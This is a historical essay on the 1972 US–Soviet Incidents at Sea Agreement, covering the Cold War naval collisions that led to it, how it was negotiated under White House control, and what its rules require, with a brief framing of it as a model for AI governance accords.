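# The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement and its use as a model for AI accords

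## Collisions between the American and Soviet navies before 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in Moscow on 25 May 1972 to stop their warships and military aircraft from endangering one another on and over the high seas. It prohibits certain actions by captains and pilots near the other side's units. The two navies report incidents through naval attachés, the naval officers posted to embassies, and meet once a year to review how the rules are working. The Federation of American Scientists classes the agreement as a confidence-building measure, which is a step that lowers the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failed communication without changing the size or weaponry of the forces.

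People who work on AI governance now cite the agreement because two rivals with little trust in each other agreed on safe conduct while they continued to compete. Governments and companies racing to build advanced AI may be in a similar position. How well the comparison holds depends partly on what problem the two navies had.

### The law on the high seas

The best-known collisions between the two navies in the 1960s happened on the high seas, which are open to all states, so neither navy could order the other to leave. They were well outside any territorial sea, the coastal belt under one state's sovereignty. The limit of the territorial sea is now 12 nautical miles, but states had not agreed on a figure in the 1960s. The Soviet Union claimed 12 miles, while the United States recognised three.

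Neither side could punish the other's captains. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which both countries had ratified, obliges each state to ensure the safety of its own ships, including their signals and the prevention of collisions. But warships are immune from the jurisdiction of every state except their own. Only a captain's own government could therefore discipline him for a dangerous manoeuvre, and it usually thought he was in the right.

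Both navies were still bound by the rules of the road, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which apply to warships and merchant ships alike. The version in use dated from 1960, and a 1972 convention later replaced it. When two ships meet, the rules require one to keep clear and the other to hold its course and speed. When two powered ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. An overtaking ship must keep clear of the ship ahead. A carrier launching aircraft at night shows special lights to warn other ships that it cannot get out of the way.

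The navigation rules assumed that two ships had met by chance and wanted to get past each other, but a destroyer might have orders to follow a carrier for days. The rules did not limit how long it could follow, forbid it to aim its guns, or cover aircraft in flight. A shadowing captain could even exploit them by placing his ship off the carrier's starboard bow, which nominally gave him the right of way. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind to launch aircraft, so it then had to choose between breaking off the launch and risking a collision.

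### From the air to the sea

The first deaths came in the air. After 1945, American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate Soviet radars, and Soviet fighters attacked them. The historian David Winkler, quoted in the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018), says the air duels of 1945 to 1960 killed more than one hundred American and Soviet aviators. On 8 April 1950, four Soviet fighters shot down a US Navy patrol plane with ten men aboard, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Cold War Aviation Incidents*. Moscow said the plane had been over Latvia, but it crashed a few miles off the coast. American fighters also shot down a Soviet passenger plane in July 1953, McKinney (2019) notes in a review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*.

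Satellites took over much of this work after 1960, and the contest moved to sea. McKinney dates the Soviet leadership's new interest in its navy from July 1960, when the American submarine George Washington fired a ballistic missile while submerged. That interest first produced a fleet of spy ships that looked like fishing trawlers and followed American carriers. Warships came later in the decade, when, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that could sail to trouble spots worldwide. Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, follows Winkler in tracing the incidents to the build-up that the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, directed after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and to the Vietnam War, which put the two fleets in the same waters.

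By 1971, according to a NATO paper, the Soviet Union had about 200 submarines capable of long-range operations. In 1968 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Moorer, told a House subcommittee that Soviet operations were "becoming unmistakably more aggressive" and that 50 to 100 trawler-type boats were gathering electronic intelligence (Reuters report, reprinted in Taylor 2018, *Rolling Thunder Remembered 9 October 1968*). The hearings concerned the state of American naval strength, so Moorer had some reason to stress the threat. Taylor also reprints a news story about another admiral's speech. It cites the editor of the yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships*, who read Soviet strategy as defensive.

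Contact became routine for the crews. In Smithsonian magazine's *Eye to Eye with a Bear*, a pilot recalls that when the carrier Forrestal left the Mediterranean in March 1966, it began "Bear Watch", the lookout for Soviet Tu-95 bombers, as soon as it had cleared Gibraltar. The CIA's *President's Daily Brief* for 1 February 1968 gave only a few lines to a collision between an American destroyer and a Soviet freighter in the Sea of Japan, and added that at least five Soviet ships were still watching the American task groups there.

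Harassment usually meant ships shadowing carriers, cutting across bows or aiming guns, and aircraft flying low over decks. Soviet or Chinese forces harassed the American spy ship Banner on ten missions between 1965 and 1967. According to RallyPoint's *SIGINT Collection Ships*, this included one minor collision and the signal "Heave to or I will open fire."

American accounts mostly attribute this behaviour to Soviet captains, but a secret Soviet list describes the other side acting in much the same way. Zozulya (1962), in *Memo on the Operation of Foreign Naval Vessels Against Soviet Ships*, recorded fourteen encounters between January and September 1962, all with Soviet merchant or fishing vessels. On 17 May, near Cuba, the American destroyer Lawrence ran alongside the transport Ivan Sechenov at about 200 metres for half an hour and asked about its cargo and its captain's name. When the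 transport did not answer, the destroyer's crew sounded a battle alert and aimed a gun at it.

### The Walker, the Essex and the Ark Royal

On 9 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer began following the American carrier Hornet, which was exercising in the Sea of Japan. The carrier's destroyer escorts responded by "shouldering", or placing themselves between the Soviet ship and the carrier. USS Walker took over this task the next morning. Winkler describes what followed in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). Over two hours an observer counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards, two of them to within fifty feet. At 11:06 the ships collided and scraped along each other for about a minute. The collision tore a radio antenna and dented a vent on the Walker, and left a whaleboat dangling over the Soviet destroyer's side. Late the next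 afternoon a second Soviet destroyer turned left across the Walker's bow and the two collided. That collision left a hole above the waterline in each ship, six inches across in the American hull and eight in the Soviet one. Neither collision appears to have injured anyone.

American histories are probably wrong to name the Besslednyi as the first Soviet ship that collided with the USS Walker in 1967. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) draws on a 2005 memoir by Anatoly Sobolev, who commanded the ship and said it was the Veskii. Sobolev's account is partisan and blames the Americans throughout, but he is unlikely to have mistaken which ship he commanded. A sailor who served in the Besslednyi in 1968 had also never heard of any collision. Russian sources identify the second destroyer as the Gordyi.

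Each side took the other's preparations as proof that the collision was deliberate. The Walker's captain, Stephan McClaren, believed the second Soviet ship had rammed him on purpose because within two minutes it flashed him a message accusing him of breaking the rules of the road, and he thought nobody could have composed it that fast. Gorshkov told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the Walker's crew must have planned to collide, since they had already lowered fenders over the side. Both details fit just as well with crews who expected a collision after so many near misses.

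The next deaths came on 25 May 1968, when a Soviet Tu-16 reconnaissance bomber crashed after flying low past the American carrier Essex, without any contact between the two sides. The bomber made three passes, the last of them very low, and the pilot lost control as he was leaving, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. An American pilot waiting on the catapult saw the top ten feet of the bomber's tail go by ahead of him, according to Station HYPO's *The time a Soviet TU-16 (BADGER) bomber crashed into the sea* (2026). All six crew died, though the user-edited Aviation Safety Network (2016) gives the number as three, which looks like an error. Accounts also disagree on whether the bomber crashed in the North Sea or, as The Aviationist's *That Time A Soviet Tu-16 Badger Crashed Into The Sea* (2016) has it, the Norwegian Sea; the debris lay about 240 km west of Norway. Washington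 had proposed talks on safety at sea earlier that spring, so the crash cannot have prompted the proposal.

The third case involved a British carrier, HMS Ark Royal. On the night of 9 November 1970 it was launching aircraft between Malta and Crete when a Soviet Kotlin-class destroyer approached from its starboard bow. The carrier put its engines full astern but still hit the destroyer's port quarter. The impact threw seven Soviet sailors into the sea. Rescuers recovered five and two were lost, according to the Imperial War Museum caption in CVCE's *Collision between a Russian Kotlin destroyer and the British aircraft carrier*, which also records a hole in the Ark Royal above the waterline. A minister told Parliament in a written answer that it was the only collision between British and Soviet warships in ten years (Hansard, 1970).

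Britain and the Soviet Union based their arguments on the same navigation rules. Lord Carrington, the British defence secretary, told the House of Lords that the Ark Royal was showing the lights of a ship that could not easily manoeuvre (Hansard, 1970). The Soviet defence ministry's newspaper *Red Star* replied that those lights came on only four minutes before the impact. It said the carrier had sped up and turned across the path of a destroyer that had priority because it was coming from the carrier's right (NZPA-Reuter, *Moscow Blames Ark Royal*). Winkler sides with the British and calls the destroyer's approach a deliberate attempt to disrupt flight operations. Fault depends largely on when the lights came on. The two navies could have examined that question together using logs and witnesses, but the board of inquiry Carrington promised was purely British.

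### What harassment was for, and how it could have spread

Both navies benefited from close contact. The Japan Institute of International Affairs lists a strategic presence in the other's sphere, intelligence, and support for claims of sovereignty. Sobolev recalls in his memoir that Soviet intelligence officers aboard his ship wanted photographs of the USS Davidson, a new type of escort, so he had to come within 200 to 300 metres of it. The American escorts tried to prevent this, but he got the pictures. Close manoeuvring could also disrupt a carrier's flight operations or hinder spying. The Institute for National Strategic Studies explains later Chinese harassment of American surveillance ships as an effort to make their work harder and riskier, and the treatment of the Banner fits that description.

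American ships used shouldering to keep Soviet shadowers away from their carriers. Western navies also shadowed Soviet ships. When a peer asked Carrington whether NATO ships ever kept close company with Soviet ones on manoeuvres, he answered that "we also do this but at very safe limits".

These encounters were not very dangerous while the Soviet ships involved were unarmed trawlers, but, as McKinney observes, that changed when both ships were destroyers. A captain who sees guns swing towards his ship, or a bomber coming in at deck height, has seconds to decide whether it is a rehearsal or an attack, and the two look identical until someone fires. Reports of the Walker's collisions quickly reached the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington by "flash" message. After the second collision, Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, suggested giving captains specific guidance on protecting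 their ships, including the use of weapons. Gorshkov called Ford irresponsible, but he also warned, in an *Izvestia* article quoted by the Naval Historical Foundation, of what could follow if the crews of colliding warships opened fire. McKinney adds that Soviet officials apparently feared that their own young and inexperienced officers might set off a confrontation.

The EastWest Institute's *What Two Russian Jets Can Teach Us about the South China Sea* disputes this, emphasizing that none of the hundreds of serious Cold War incidents between the two navies led to an exchange of fire. It argues that harassment reflects a bad relationship and does little to make it worse. The argument is persuasive for ships but weaker for aircraft, because people were killed in shootings between 1945 and 1960, though even those shootings did not start a war. The record suggests that any one incident was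 unlikely to escalate. But the two nuclear-armed states were by then in daily contact at sea, so even a small risk was worth reducing.

### Protest notes and public accusations

Before 1972 the two governments handled these incidents as they handled other disputes, by sending diplomatic notes, summoning envoys and making speeches. After the worst air incidents, complaints went to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice. Neither could do much, because the Soviet Union refused to accept the court's jurisdiction and could veto censure in the Security Council.

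Protests sometimes got results. On 2 June 1967, American aircraft attacking an anti-aircraft battery in North Vietnam hit the Soviet freighter Turkestan and killed one of its crew. Moscow protested at once. Washington first replied that North Vietnamese fire had struck the ship, then sent an apology, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. But Washington had no wish to repeat a stray attack on a moored merchant ship, whereas shadowing and shouldering were policy.

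The Walker affair shows that diplomatic protests did little to change naval policy. Moscow formally protested in August 1966 about American ships, including the Walker, screening a Soviet destroyer, but nine months later the Walker was doing the same job in the same sea. After the first collision, the State Department summoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Yuri Chernyakov, and protested orally. A second collision followed within a day, and Washington protested again. Moscow then summoned the American ambassador and complained of acts "of a premeditated, arrogant nature". In its note, Moscow also objected to the Americans holding an exercise near the Soviet coast at all, although *Izvestia* put the first collision 115 miles out. The question of which ship should have turned, and when, had become part of a larger political grievance, and neither government could easily admit fault while Ford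 and Gorshkov were trading insults in public.

Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that traditional diplomacy produced "mixed results" and that the navy-to-navy channel the agreement later opened did more to change how the two fleets behaved. McKinney's main criticism of Winkler's later book is that it uses virtually no Russian sources, which leaves it unclear how Soviet officials saw these diplomatic exchanges. On the Walker collisions, at least, the Soviet press and Sobolev's memoir support Winkler's account. Each side protested and blamed the other entirely, and neither conceded anything.

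Moscow left the American proposal for talks unanswered for more than two years. It accepted on 10 November 1970, the day after the Ark Royal collision. The timing suggests that the deaths of two sailors in the collision influenced the decision, though one day is a short time to make a decision that had been delayed for so long.

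## Who negotiated the agreement, and under whose orders

White House records from 1971 show that a civilian led the American delegation to the INCSEA talks, diplomats arranged the talks, and President Nixon decided what the delegation could discuss. Histories of the agreement tend to credit naval officers. Smith argues in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that two nine-day sessions were enough because naval staffs held a practical discussion and kept it away from political attention. If he is right, the agencies that test advanced AI, or even the companies that build it, might be able to settle rules of safe conduct among themselves without waiting for their governments, but the White House records show much closer political control than his account implies.

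### How the talks came about

The United States proposed talks on "Safety on the Sea" on 16 April 1968, according to Winkler's paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). The Federation of American Scientists gives March, but April is probably right because Winkler gives the exact day and cites a State Department record. That record concerns an August 1970 conversation between Herbert Okun and William Shinn of the State Department and the Soviet diplomat Igor Bubnov. Diplomats were apparently still handling the proposal more than two years after the United States made it.

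The Soviets also replied through diplomats. On 10 November 1970, Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry told Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, that "competent organs" were ready to discuss how to avoid incidents between ships and aircraft. He suggested meeting in Moscow early in 1971. "Competent organs" presumably meant the navy and the defence ministry, in which case the Foreign Ministry was passing on a decision that others had made.

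The Ark Royal collision of the previous evening probably had less to do with this than the timing suggests. Klosson mentioned it to Washington as a possible reason, but Winkler dismisses the idea, arguing that no bureaucracy reacts that quickly. The two diplomats were in any case meeting about a small plane that had flown into a storm on 21 October and landed by mistake in Soviet Armenia. It was carrying General Edward Scherrer, who headed the American military aid mission in Turkey. The Soviet authorities held the passengers for almost three weeks, while the press compared the flight to that of the U-2 spy plane in 1960. On 9 November the authorities agreed to release everyone the next day.

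Klosson's other guess was that Moscow wanted a friendly gesture involving the military to make up for the Scherrer affair. Winkler thinks the affair only gave Soviet officials a convenient moment to deliver their answer. Winkler's explanation seems more likely, since talks with the US Navy were a large step just to make up for detaining a general.

### Instructions from the White House

The talks did not open until October 1971, at least partly because officials in Washington spent the spring working out a position. Nixon ordered a study on 19 February through the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971). The council brought together the president's main advisers on foreign and defence policy, and Henry Kissinger ran its staff. Officials had to set out the issues, compare possible American proposals, estimate what the Soviets would want and draw up a negotiating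 plan. Nixon wanted them to focus on the military and intelligence aspects, but also to consider wider relations with Moscow, international law and the interests of American allies.

The group that carried out this study had members from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the council's staff. The Navy had no seat of its own, so it had to make its case through Defense or through its admiral on the Joint Chiefs. An assistant secretary of state normally chaired such groups. This group's deadline was 8 March.

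Nixon issued his decision on 26 May 1971 in a document that the Nixon Library lists as National Security Decision Memorandum 110. He used the same kind of document to instruct his delegates to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations on nuclear missiles. He limited what the American delegation could discuss in Moscow, excluding encounters between the two sides' aircraft in flight, and required its leader to report to him afterwards.

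### The delegations and the Moscow round

John Warner led the American delegation as Under Secretary of the Navy, the second most senior civilian in the Navy Department. He had served in the Navy and the Marine Corps as a young man, but he was a lawyer and political appointee who later became a senator. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2022) describes him as the man who negotiated the accord for the United States. Naval officers such as Captain Robert Congdon served under him.

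The navy was more dominant on the Soviet side. When Warner's party arrived in Moscow, their hosts assured them that they would not face the usual hindrances, because the navy was running the visit. Gorshkov, who signed the agreement for the Soviet Union, was an admiral, although he was also a deputy minister of defence.

It is harder to establish who gave the Soviet delegation its orders, because histories of the talks rely heavily on American sources. The delegation must have had orders, since a Soviet commander could not have committed his country to an agreement with the United States without the party leadership's approval. Korniyenko's message shows that the Foreign Ministry was also involved from the start.

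The Federation of American Scientists dates the Moscow round to 1 October 1971, which looks too early. Moss's U.S. Naval Institute article puts it in the week when the two governments announced that Nixon would visit Moscow the following May. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* (2006) dates that announcement to 12 October. The American delegation then spent the weekend of 16 and 17 October in Leningrad. By then the two sides had agreed on most issues, and the main remaining dispute was over the fixed minimum distances that Moscow wanted to set between ships and aircraft.

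At the end of the Moscow round, Warner and the Soviet chairman signed a text *ad referendum*, or subject to approval by their governments. Their signatures confirmed that they had agreed on the wording, but either government could still reject it or ask for changes.

Warner's report reached Nixon with a covering note from the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, who agreed with it. Kissinger's adviser on Soviet affairs, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, dealt with the report on 4 November. *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971) also contains a memorandum in which Kissinger summarised the result for the president. The text met all the major American objectives. Warner thought this was partly because the Soviets had been willing to postpone subjects his instructions barred him from discussing, mostly encounters between aircraft.

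Warner did not think the Soviets had dropped those subjects. He expected them to withhold final approval of the Moscow text until after a second round, in which they would want the United States to make some concessions on aircraft. His instructions did not allow him to offer any, so he recommended another study that would let the president decide whether to continue.

### A naval understanding or a governmental agreement

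Sonnenfeldt thought seeking a more formal understanding was probably in the American interest. But he first wanted other departments to examine the risks, and he wanted a negotiating position that would "adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests". A week later, on 11 November, Kissinger (1971) ordered the study on Nixon's behalf in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*.

The officials had until 8 December to review the Moscow text and judge whether a second round was worth the risk. They also had to consider whether to finalise what the two delegations had already agreed before moving on to anything else. Kissinger singled out American military aircraft flying near Soviet ships, and near Soviet military aircraft over the high seas. The same five bodies took part as in February, still without a separate seat for the Navy, but this time the chairman came from the Defense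 Department.

Nixon also wanted recommendations on the form of any agreement. Kissinger gave two examples, a "service-to-service" understanding and an agreement between the two governments. In a service-to-service understanding, each navy would have promised the other that its captains and pilots would behave in certain ways. The navies could presumably have revised it between themselves, and it would have attracted less attention. But it would have had less authority, and a navy could not have made promises for its country's air force. That was a serious drawback if the Soviets wanted rules for encounters between aircraft, because both air forces also flew over the sea.

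The Nixon administration chose to make the accord an agreement between governments. The Nixon Library lists the decision as memorandum 150, dated 11 February 1972. The final agreement's title names the governments of the United States and the Soviet Union as the parties, and the State Department printed it in its official series of treaties and other international agreements. In American law it is an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without a Senate vote, although Smith calls it a treaty. Moss notes that turning it into a treaty would require Senate ratification. The administration thus gave the accord the authority of both governments while avoiding a public debate in Congress.

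Washington also seems to have made some concession on aircraft, since the final text requires pilots to be careful when approaching the other side's aircraft as well as its ships. If so, the concession followed a White House review and did not come from Warner or the officers with him.

Nixon kept this kind of control after the signing. Kissinger (1973), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 215*, told departments that no agreement with the Soviet Union could be "signed, initialled or otherwise concluded" without the president's approval. He issued that order in early May 1973, a few weeks before the two governments extended the incidents agreement to protect non-military ships.

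### The summit deadline

More than four years passed between the American proposal and the signing, though Smith's two sessions lasted only nine days each. The delegations spent much more of that time waiting for their governments than negotiating. The Soviets took over two and a half years to reply, and the delegations first met almost a year later. Nearly seven months then passed between the Moscow round and the Washington round of May 1972.

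The approaching summit gave both governments a reason to finish the agreement. In August 1971, before Warner's delegation arrived in October, they had agreed that Nixon would visit Moscow in late May 1972. According to the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), American officials used the negotiations before each summit of the 1970s to settle differences so that the leaders would have specific agreements to announce. They also deliberately sought results that would improve the president's image. Nixon was up for re-election in November 1972, and his interest in a summit had grown as the election year approached.

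The Washington round finished only days before Nixon left for Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists dates it to 17 May, which was probably on or near its last day, because a nine-day session that opened on the 17th would have lasted until the day of the signing. In Moss's view, the incidents agreement was "shoehorned" into the summit. It was one of nearly a dozen agreements signed there, including others on space, medicine and the environment, and the agreements on nuclear missiles overshadowed it.

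Moss also argues that the accord was possible only because the Soviets stopped insisting on fixed distances, in return for a promise that they could raise the subject again. The summit may help explain why they gave way. A deadline would have made a limited agreement in May more attractive than a fuller one later, and Soviet leaders wanted the summit to succeed too. This is an inference from the timing, and the Soviet navy may simply have decided that it could accept an agreement without fixed distances.

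Tying the accord to the summit also put it at risk. North Vietnam launched a major offensive in the spring of 1972, and Kissinger recalls in his memoirs that one response the United States considered was harassing Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba. On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong harbour, which Soviet ships used to supply North Vietnam. Soviet leaders could have cancelled the summit in protest, and the naval agreement might then have gone unsigned, however well the officers were getting on. They went ahead with the summit. On 25 May, Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy (the department's civilian head), signed for the United States and Gorshkov signed for the Soviet Union.

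### What the naval officers contributed

The officers mainly contributed practical knowledge of the problem. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy during the talks, had taken part in the kind of behaviour the agreement was meant to stop. As captain of the USS Dewey in 1962, he had manoeuvred against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic, and he later called such encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He also admitted that both sides played the game, although official American statements always blamed the Russians. People with this experience could write a rule for the future without first establishing who had been at fault in 1967.

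This probably explains much of why the delegations, once they met, agreed on most points within about a week. Diplomats had argued over who was to blame for the Walker collisions, but the Moscow delegations had to decide what a captain should do when he comes close to a carrier. Both sides understood that question of seamanship in much the same way.

Officers could also be franker in private than their governments were in public. At a reception in Leningrad, Captain Congdon tried to talk to a young Soviet commander and noticed his hands shaking. A senior Soviet captain who was interpreting later took Congdon aside and explained that the Soviet navy had grown very fast. To command its new missile cruisers, it had to either retrain older officers who had spent their careers in coastal craft or promote young ones trained on the new weapons. It chose the young ones, and some of its leaders now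 worried that these men lacked the maturity and shiphandling skill to avoid an accident. The leaders had invited the Americans partly "to implement some controls".

Congdon told Winkler this story about twenty years later and was paraphrasing from memory, so the exact words are unreliable. The substance is more believable, because the admission was awkward for a Soviet officer to make and McKinney attributes the same fear to Soviet officials. The Foreign Ministry is unlikely to have made such an admission in a diplomatic note.

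### Safety and other aims

In a talk described in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, the Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues from American government records that the US and Soviet governments cared more about reducing incidents in a way that suited their other strategic and tactical aims than about cooperating to solve a shared safety problem. In his view, the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing it.

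The White House papers support Zhang on the American side. Before both the first and second rounds of talks, Nixon's officials had to assess the effect on intelligence gathering. Winkler gives two reasons why the United States refused fixed distances. It was concerned about intelligence, and the distances might set a bad precedent for negotiations on the law of the sea. American officials wanted fewer collisions, but not if it meant losing the ability to watch the Soviet fleet from close by.

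Winkler gives more weight to what the Soviet navy wanted for itself. It had long been the junior service in the Soviet armed forces, and the talks made it the only service with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, told Winkler that the Soviet navy could not yet match the Americans in a conventional war, so an agreement that treated the two fleets as equals would raise its standing abroad. Winkler also mentions that Western navies could easily have interfered in a crisis with the Soviet merchant fleet, whose capacity had grown from two million tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s.

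These accounts overlap, because prestige and the protection of shipping are also strategic aims. Winkler also accepts the simpler explanation that neither navy wanted damaged ships or an accidental battle. On Soviet thinking, though, he relies heavily on interviews he conducted with American officers long after the events. The case that Washington put its own strategic interests first is therefore stronger than the case that Moscow did.

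INCSEA was a navy-to-navy agreement in that the US Navy Department and the Soviet navy negotiated its text, signed it and took responsibility for making it work. The parties to it, however, were the two governments. On the American side, the president set the limits of the talks, decided whether they should continue and had the final word on the result.

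## What the rules require of ships and aircraft

The INCSEA rules are most precise about threatening gestures and least precise about distance. A crew may not aim a gun at a passing ship of the other navy or shine a searchlight at its bridge. But a captain who comes close only has to stay "well clear", and must judge for himself how far that is.

Articles I to VI define terms and set the rules for captains and pilots. The other four cover exchanging information about incidents, the agreement's duration, the annual review and a committee to study fixed distances. The agreement took effect the day it was signed and renews automatically every three years unless either government gives six months' notice.

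### Which ships and aircraft, and where

Article I covers warships and naval auxiliaries, including tankers, survey ships and Soviet spy trawlers. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to the American fleet, confirms that the rules bind Russian electronic reconnaissance ships. Captains can usually recognize naval auxiliaries by sight, because Russian ones fly a special flag and American ones have blue and gold markings on their funnels. Submarines have to follow the rules only when they are on the surface.

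The agreement also applies to crewed military aircraft, whichever service flies them. On the American side, it binds Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Coast Guard units at sea as well as the Navy, even when they are under NATO command. This is one result of Nixon's decision to make the agreement between governments.

The agreement's 1972 title uses the term "high seas", which became ambiguous once coastal states began claiming exclusive economic zones, where they control fishing and minerals. The Naval War College's *Annotated Supplement to the Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (1997) interprets the agreement as covering those zones too. By 2008 the US Navy was using a title that refers to waters outside the limits of the territorial sea, which clearly includes the zones.

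### Keeping clear

Article II obliges each government to instruct its captains to observe the rules of the road strictly, in letter and spirit. Captains already had to follow those rules, but now each government also had a duty to the other to make them do so. The word "spirit" mattered because a ship shadowing a carrier could arguably obey the letter of the rules while using them to block an aircraft launch, by placing itself off the carrier's starboard bow to claim the right of way.

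In the same article, both governments recognised that their freedom to operate on the high seas rests on international law, as codified in the 1958 convention. After 1972 it was harder for Moscow to object, as it had in 1967, to American exercises near the Soviet coast, at least those beyond the territorial sea.

Article III contains most of the rules for ships. Its first paragraph requires ships operating near each other to remain well clear, except when the rules of the road oblige one of them to hold its course and speed. The exception exists because the ship that must give way needs to be able to predict what the other will do. The rule was a response to close approaches like those to the Walker in 1967. An officer on the other ship can measure the gap by radar or photograph it, but proving that it was too small is harder. The text gives no minimum distance in metres, which Washington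 had refused to include, and a gap that is safe at five knots in daylight may be dangerous at twenty-five knots at night.

Britain and Russia later drew up a rule that uses specific distances without setting a minimum. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021) would amend a similar agreement that Britain signed with the Soviet Union in 1986. It would require ships to contact each other when they come within 20 cables (about 3.7 kilometres) by day, or 30 cables (about 5.6 kilometres) at night or in poor visibility. Ships could still come closer, but both crews could check whether anyone had made the call. The protocol had not entered into force when the British government published it in June 2021.

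Ships that meet a formation, meaning two or more ships sailing and manoeuvring together, must not hinder its "evolutions", or changes of course and arrangement. This protects carrier groups from a destroyer that cuts in among the escorts. The two sides may well disagree about whether an intruder hindered the formation, because everyone present can see the intruder but only the formation's commander knows for certain what he had been about to do. Formations themselves may not manoeuvre through busy waters where an internationally recognised scheme separates the shipping lanes. That rule mainly protects merchant ships, and a breach is easy to establish because the lanes appear on charts.

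The agreement permits surveillance, which neither navy wanted to give up. A ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, and must not endanger the other ship or "embarrass" it, which in nautical usage means to hamper its movements. It must also act early to keep out of the way. The U.S. Navy regards this as one of the main additions to the rules of the road, which do not fully account for surveillance. The agreement does not limit how long a ship may follow another, so a captain who is being followed has grounds to complain only if the other ship gets in his way.

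Ships must also keep clear of a ship that is launching or landing aircraft or taking on supplies at sea. Two ships transferring fuel sail side by side with hoses between them, so, like a carrier launching aircraft, they can't turn suddenly. This rule closes much of the starboard-bow loophole. A captain might still argue that the rules of the road required him to hold his course once he was off a carrier's starboard bow, but he would have trouble explaining why he had gone there during flight operations.

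Article V also requires a carrier to signal its intention to begin launching or landing aircraft when ships of the other side are in sight. If the other ship acknowledges the signal, both ships can log the time, which helps with disputes about timing like the one over the Ark Royal's lights. Britain was not a party to the 1972 agreement, so at first this helped only American and Soviet ships.

### Guns, searchlights and low passes

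The sixth paragraph of Article III bans crews from simulating an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes or other weapons at passing ships of the other side. They also may not launch objects towards those ships or light up their bridges with searchlights. Crews had aimed guns and had also shone spotlights at each other's bridges, as Moss recounts for the U.S. Naval Institute. A searchlight at close range destroys the night vision of the officers steering the ship when they most need it.

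Aiming weapons at the other side is the easiest breach for its crew to detect, since a threatening gesture only works if they notice it. It is harder to prove afterwards. A still photograph may show a gun that happens to point at the camera during a test, so the U.S. Navy wants video or a series of photographs showing how the weapon moved. The agreement allows tests, but crews must still keep their weapons from pointing at the other side's ships and aircraft during them.

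Article IV requires pilots to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, particularly a ship that is launching or landing planes. It bans them from simulating attacks, performing aerobatics over ships or dropping objects near ships in a hazardous way. According to the U.S. Navy, no internationally recognised rules of conduct had previously governed such encounters between aircraft, or between aircraft and ships.

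A crew on deck can see aerobatics or a falling object. A mock attack is harder to identify, because a bomber on a reconnaissance run may fly straight and low over a ship just as it would on a bombing run. The duty of caution is the hardest to enforce, because observers can estimate a plane's height and distance but may disagree with the pilot about what is prudent.

In 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 crashed after passing the Essex. Accounts of the crash describe very low passes but mention no aerobatics or mock attack, so if the agreement had been in force, the American case would probably have rested only on the general duty of "caution and prudence."

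Article V also requires aircraft flying in darkness or on instruments to show navigation lights whenever feasible. Another crew can see whether the lights are on, but it usually cannot tell whether the pilot had a good reason for switching them off.

### Warning of dangerous activities

Under Article VI, each side must broadcast a warning of any action on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test. The warning must come "not less than three to five days in advance, as a rule". This wording is loose, because it gives a range instead of a single minimum and "as a rule" allows exceptions. Even so, this may be the easiest rule to check, because the warnings go out on the ordinary radio service for mariners. Anyone who sees missiles fall into the sea can find out whether a warning was given beforehand.

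The Naval War College explains that foreign ships and aircraft may enter a declared warning area in international waters and watch what happens there, as long as they do not interfere. A navy therefore could not use the notice rule to keep the other side's spy ships away from a missile test. The British–Russian protocol of 2021 would also require "maximum caution" in areas that the other side has announced, but it would not ban entry.

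### Merchant and fishing ships

The 1972 rules protected only military ships and aircraft, although merchant crews had also faced harassment. The two governments dealt with part of this problem in a protocol that they signed in Washington on 22 May 1973 and that took effect the same day. The Federation of American Scientists says the protocol came out of the first meeting of the agreement's committee, while the U.S. Navy says the two sides negotiated it during the first annual review. Both may be right, because the committee reported to the review.

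Under the protocol, warships and military aircraft may not simulate attacks on the other side's non-military ships by aiming weapons at them. They also may not launch or drop objects near such ships in a way that endangers the ships or navigation. Each government must inform its merchant and fishing fleets about the agreement's safety provisions, but the crews do not have to do anything in return or learn special signals.

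The protocol would have only partly protected the Soviet transport Ivan Sechenov in its 1962 encounter with the American destroyer Lawrence. It would have forbidden the destroyer's crew to aim a gun at the transport. But it did not extend the surveillance rules to merchant ships, so the destroyer could still have sailed alongside at 200 metres and asked questions, and the Soviet captain would have had only the ordinary rules of the road to rely on.

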